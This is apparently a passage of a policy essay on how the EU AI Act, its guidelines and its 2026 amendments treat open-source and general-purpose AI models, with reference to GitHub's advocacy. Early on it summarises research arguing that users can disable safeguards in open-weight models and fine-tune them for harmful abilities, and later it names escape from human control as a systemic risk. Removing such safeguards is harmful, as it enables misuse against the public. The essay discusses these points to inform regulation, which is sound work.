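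The most detailed safety argument came in November 2023, while the three EU institutions were still negotiating. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer cannot take them back if the model turns out to be dangerous. Users can remove the safeguards, and those with enough skill and computing power can train the model further to give it harmful abilities. If the developer later fixes a flaw, nobody has to install the new version, and anyone who wants to misuse the model has good reason not to.

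In ordinary software, openness tends to help defenders, because many people can find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues expected this to change for very capable models, because flaws in a model take longer to study and are harder to fix. They were most concerned about models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

The coalition's two tiers have a weakness, because whether somebody sells a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A criminal can do as much harm with a free copy as with a paid one. The coalition accepted a duty to build in safeguards against illegal output, but Seger and colleagues wrote that no reliable method existed to stop users from disabling safeguards in an open model.

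They believed open source had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and they wanted restrictions only on some highly capable models. For those, they recommended a risk assessment before release that considered how others might modify the model. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Cihon and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman for comments, though that does not mean either agreed with the paper.

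### Scrutiny and competition

The coalition argued that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can find out why a model produces harmful results. Its best example was Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into flattering illustrations and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, a model trained on LAION's public dataset, and a journalist found images in the dataset that encouraged such results. The coalition noted that closed systems show similar biases, but that outsiders have much less chance of tracing the cause.

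The example is a stronger argument for publishing training data than for publishing weights, and a developer can do one without the other. Seger and colleagues suggested giving researchers and auditors special access to closed models instead. This would avoid some of the risk, but a developer that controls access could turn away critics.

The coalition's other argument was about competition. Adapting an existing foundation model costs far less than training one, so open models allow small firms to compete. Heavy duties would favour companies that can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank outside the coalition, largely agreed. It warned in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that imposing every duty on every provider would strengthen the firms already ahead, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.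 This is a good argument for lighter duties on small providers, but it applies equally to a small company with a closed model.

Brakel and Uuk thought that investment, computing power and talent, rather than regulation, would decide Europe's place in AI. They also expected that strict duties on the original developers would help small European firms, because those firms would learn more about the models they bought.

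The joint paper offered some evidence that open-source AI does not come only from large companies. Of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, individuals owned nine, academic groups and start-ups nine, and large technology companies two. But a popular project may be a tool or an app built on somebody else's model, so the count is weak evidence of who would have faced the duties in Article 28b.

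The argument about scrutiny and competition has changed less since 2023 than the argument about safety. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing models were arguably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. That judgement does not automatically apply to the much more capable open models of 2026, and a rule that exempts models because they are free becomes riskier as free models improve.

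## How much of what GitHub asked for is in the law today?

Under the final Act, most people who publish open-source code or a narrow model have no duties, which is most of what GitHub wanted in 2022. Open general-purpose models are exempt from some duties, although Parliament's 2023 text had excluded them from its open-source exemption. The most powerful models get no exemption, whatever their licence.

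### Open-source systems and components

GitHub's argument that a model is not yet an AI system now appears in Recital 97. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act quotes its statement that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. The student who posts only a CV-scoring model therefore hasn't supplied a high-risk system.

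Article 2(12) covers complete systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* explains that the Act does not apply to systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to disclosure rules. GitHub had accepted from the start that the Act should cover free high-risk systems. The three exceptions leave only minimal-risk systems exempt, and Osborne says the Act imposes no duties on these anyway, which is nearly right. The exemption does spare open-source projects from Article 4, which asks providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI, but few volunteer projects have staff to train.

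Article 25(4) helps contributors more. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires a firm that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of its parts, covering the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. People who publish tools or components under an open-source licence are exempt. GitHub asked for this exemption in 2022. Mozilla wanted contributors to publish the necessary information in return, but the European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to do so, through model cards and similar documents.

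Under *Recital 103*, contributors lose these protections for components that are sold or "otherwise monetised", for example through paid technical support. Posting a component on an open repository does not by itself count as monetisation. Parliament's 2023 text went further and did not treat posting as placing the component on the market.

### What open general-purpose models still owe

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models:

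- write technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to firms that want to build the model into their systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The provider of an open-source model is exempt from the first two obligations if it also publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Article 54(6) (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) also exempts open-source providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there.

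The other two duties remain because, according to *Recital 104*, openly releasing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer complied with copyright law. The copyright policy must respect the opt-outs that rightholders can declare under the 2019 Copyright Directive. These opt-outs limit the text-and-data-mining exception Vollmer had sought.

Article 53 is in some respects lighter than what GitHub and its allies had offered to accept. The lower tier of their joint paper included duties to reduce foreseeable risks, check training data for bias and document the model for downstream firms. Article 53 does not require any of these from the provider of an ordinary open model. It also does not require a quality management system or registration in the EU database.

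Article 25(4)'s exemption for open-source suppliers excludes general-purpose models, so a firm that builds its hiring product on EleutherAI's language model instead of the student's appears to need a written agreement with EleutherAI. Yet Article 53(2) excuses EleutherAI from documenting the model for such firms. A volunteer group could hardly negotiate with everyone who downloads its work. Standard published terms might be enough, but neither article provides for them.

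### Why the most powerful models get no relief

The Act's systemic-risk category is for the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission lists attacks with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks and escape from human control among the dangers. A model is presumed to belong to the category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change that threshold, exempt a model above it that turns out not to be among the most advanced, or add a model below it.

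Providers of these models have all four duties in Article 53, and those outside the EU need a representative there. They must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under Recital 104, a model's openness is not a sufficient reason to waive any of these duties.

This is closer to the position of Seger and colleagues than to the coalition's. The coalition based its upper tier on whether a model was on sale or in large-scale use, while the Act bases its upper tier on what the model can do. Computing power is a rough measure of ability, since a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, but a provider can estimate it before release.

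Some of the duties fit open models badly. A provider must take possible corrective measures after a serious incident, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public. The duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks therefore matter most before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish it.

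### The five requests

| Request in the joint paper | Outcome | What the law contains |
|---|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Partly adopted | Recital 103 describes open-source components as software and data, including models, but this is not a binding definition |
| Confirm that collaborative development and public posting bring no duties | Partly adopted | Posting is not in itself monetisation, but it can still place a model on the market |
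| Set up an AI Office and involve open-source developers | Adopted | The office exists, and open-source advocates helped shape a code of practice |
| Allow researchers limited real-world testing | Refused | The research exemption does not cover it |
| Make duties for foundation models proportionate | Partly adopted | Open models have lighter duties, except those with systemic risk |

The refusal concerns Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has the same limit. A separate procedure covers testing high-risk systems on real people. The tester submits a plan to a national authority, which has 30 days to object, and the people involved must give informed consent. The test can last six months and be extended once for another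 six.

The refusal probably matters little for most research demos. A university that puts an experimental chatbot online mainly has to make sure visitors know they are talking to a machine, and the Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. The refusal would matter more for a demo that scored real job applicants.

None of this proves that GitHub caused any clause. Parliament's legal affairs committee had already drafted an open-source exemption when GitHub proposed edits to it in October 2022, and several other organisations wanted similar things. In Tech Brew's *How big new AI regulatory pushes could affect open source*, McKinley was pleased that the Act contained something on open source but took no credit for it. She said that whether it did enough "still remains to be seen".

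There is better evidence of influence on the code of practice, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can use to show compliance. Osborne credits open-source advocates with a change to its third draft, in March 2025. The documentation form no longer required providers to have an acceptable-use policy, a list of things users may not do with a model. Open-source projects often have no such policy because their licences permit any use. Osborne does not name GitHub among the advocates.

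### What counts as open, and who counts as a provider

The Act leaves several of its terms vague, and the Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025 to clarify them. A guide on Hugging Face's site, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), explains the guidelines to developers. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. A model built only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times as many operations.

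To qualify for the exemption, a licence must give users the usual open-source freedoms, though under *Recital 102* it may require them to credit the original provider and share their versions on comparable terms. A licence fails if it allows only research, forbids commercial use or includes a general acceptable-use policy. The guidelines still allow specific, proportionate restrictions meant to protect public safety or fundamental rights. This exception could cause disputes, since companies usually present their lists of forbidden uses as safety measures.

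A provider also loses the exemption by monetising the model. This includes charging for access, making users buy a support contract, showing them advertisements on the provider's own platform, or collecting their personal data as a condition of access. The guidelines, as the guide describes them, seem to define monetisation more narrowly than Recital 103. A company that gives a model away and separately sells optional support might keep the exemption under the guidelines, while the recital could be read to deny it.

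These tests matter because the exemption gives companies a reason to describe restricted models as "open", a practice critics call openwashing. McKinley similarly complained to Tech Brew that people tend to choose whichever definition of open source suits what they are promoting. The licence test addresses this problem fairly well. The Hugging Face guide lists Meta's Llama 3-8B as an example of a model that doesn't qualify, although anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download its weights. OLMo 2 does qualify because it has an open-source licence.

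But a company can pass the test without publishing its training data, as long as it provides the summary. inno3's *Open Source and AI* criticises the Act's wording for its narrow understanding of open source in AI. McKinley probably wouldn't want a stricter rule on data, since she told Tech Brew that requiring datasets to be completely public was one of the "pitfalls" to avoid.

### One hobbyist's model

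Under the guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification changes the model significantly. The usual sign of this is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original figure is secret, the limit is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The new provider's duties under Article 53 cover only the modification.

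Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open language model with seven billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 20 million tokens (fragments of words) of recipes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the fine-tuning takes roughly 8 × 10^17 operations. If the original training took 6 × 10^23, the limit is 2 × 10^23, more than 200,000 times what the hobbyist used. If the original figure is unknown, the limit is still about 40,000 times what the hobbyist used. The hobbyist can therefore post the result without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model.

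Even a much bigger job might not bring duties, because the Act applies only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. General EU guidance on product law treats occasional supply by hobbyists as non-commercial in principle, but the Hugging Face guide warns that authorities will probably decide this case by case.

The hobbyist's duties depend more on how the model is then used. Putting it behind a public chat page creates an AI system, and the hobbyist would probably have to tell visitors that they are talking to AI. If the page ranked job applicants instead of suggesting recipes, the hobbyist would have the same duties as the student with the free CV-scoring website. If a firm builds the fine-tuned model into a hiring product, the model may still be general-purpose, in which case Article 25(4) would not exempt the hobbyist from having to make an agreement with the firm.

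### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can therefore now act against an open-source provider that released a model after the duties began and published no training-data summary.

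A 2026 amendment to the Act gives firms that build high-risk products more time to comply. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July. It postpones the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the duties because the technical standards that firms need for compliance were late. The duties don't apply to a product already on sale when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly or it is meant for public authorities.

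The delay has reversed the order GitHub wanted. At the end of 2026, a non-profit that supplies an open language model in the course of a commercial activity has duties the Commission can enforce, while a company selling a hiring tool built on that model does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The non-profit's duties are far smaller, but GitHub's main proposal has yet to be tried. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only gained time. She objects to how burdensome the high-risk rules are, and the delay does not reduce that burden.

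The amending law leaves Articles 2(8), 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6) unchanged. It changes Article 25(4) by adding "AI model" to the things a supplier needs an agreement for and introducing fines for breaches. The open-source exemption in the same paragraph still lists only tools, services, processes and components. The better reading is that the exemption still protects the student's CV-scoring model, because Recital 103 counts models as components and legislators would not have needed to exclude general-purpose models from the exemption if it covered no models. A lawyer could argue that the model has lost its protection, since the law now lists models separately from components.

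Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably generate such material without significant technical modification. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) doesn't apply to banned systems. Recital 12 of the amending law does make some allowance for open-source developers in correcting misuse, because they have less control over a published system than over a website. The difficult cases will be image generators whose safeguards users can remove. If users can do so by editing one line of published code, the developer could hardly call it a significant technical modification.

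### The Californian bill

In June 2026, GitHub opposed a rule on revoking licences in SB 1000, a proposed amendment to California's AI Transparency Act, using European practice as its model. It did so in a joint letter with Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Margaret Tucker wrote about the letter for GitHub's blog.

The coalition argued that the rule was unnecessary because the Californian law already applies directly to developers who modify AI systems and put them into use. Instead of revocation, it recommended following the EU's code of practice on transparency, under which open-source developers need only tell downstream users about good documentation practices. A notice would not stop someone determined to remove a label from AI-generated images. Revoking the licence would give the developer a legal claim against that person but would not disable the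 copy they had already downloaded. The state could act against that person whether or not the licence was revoked.
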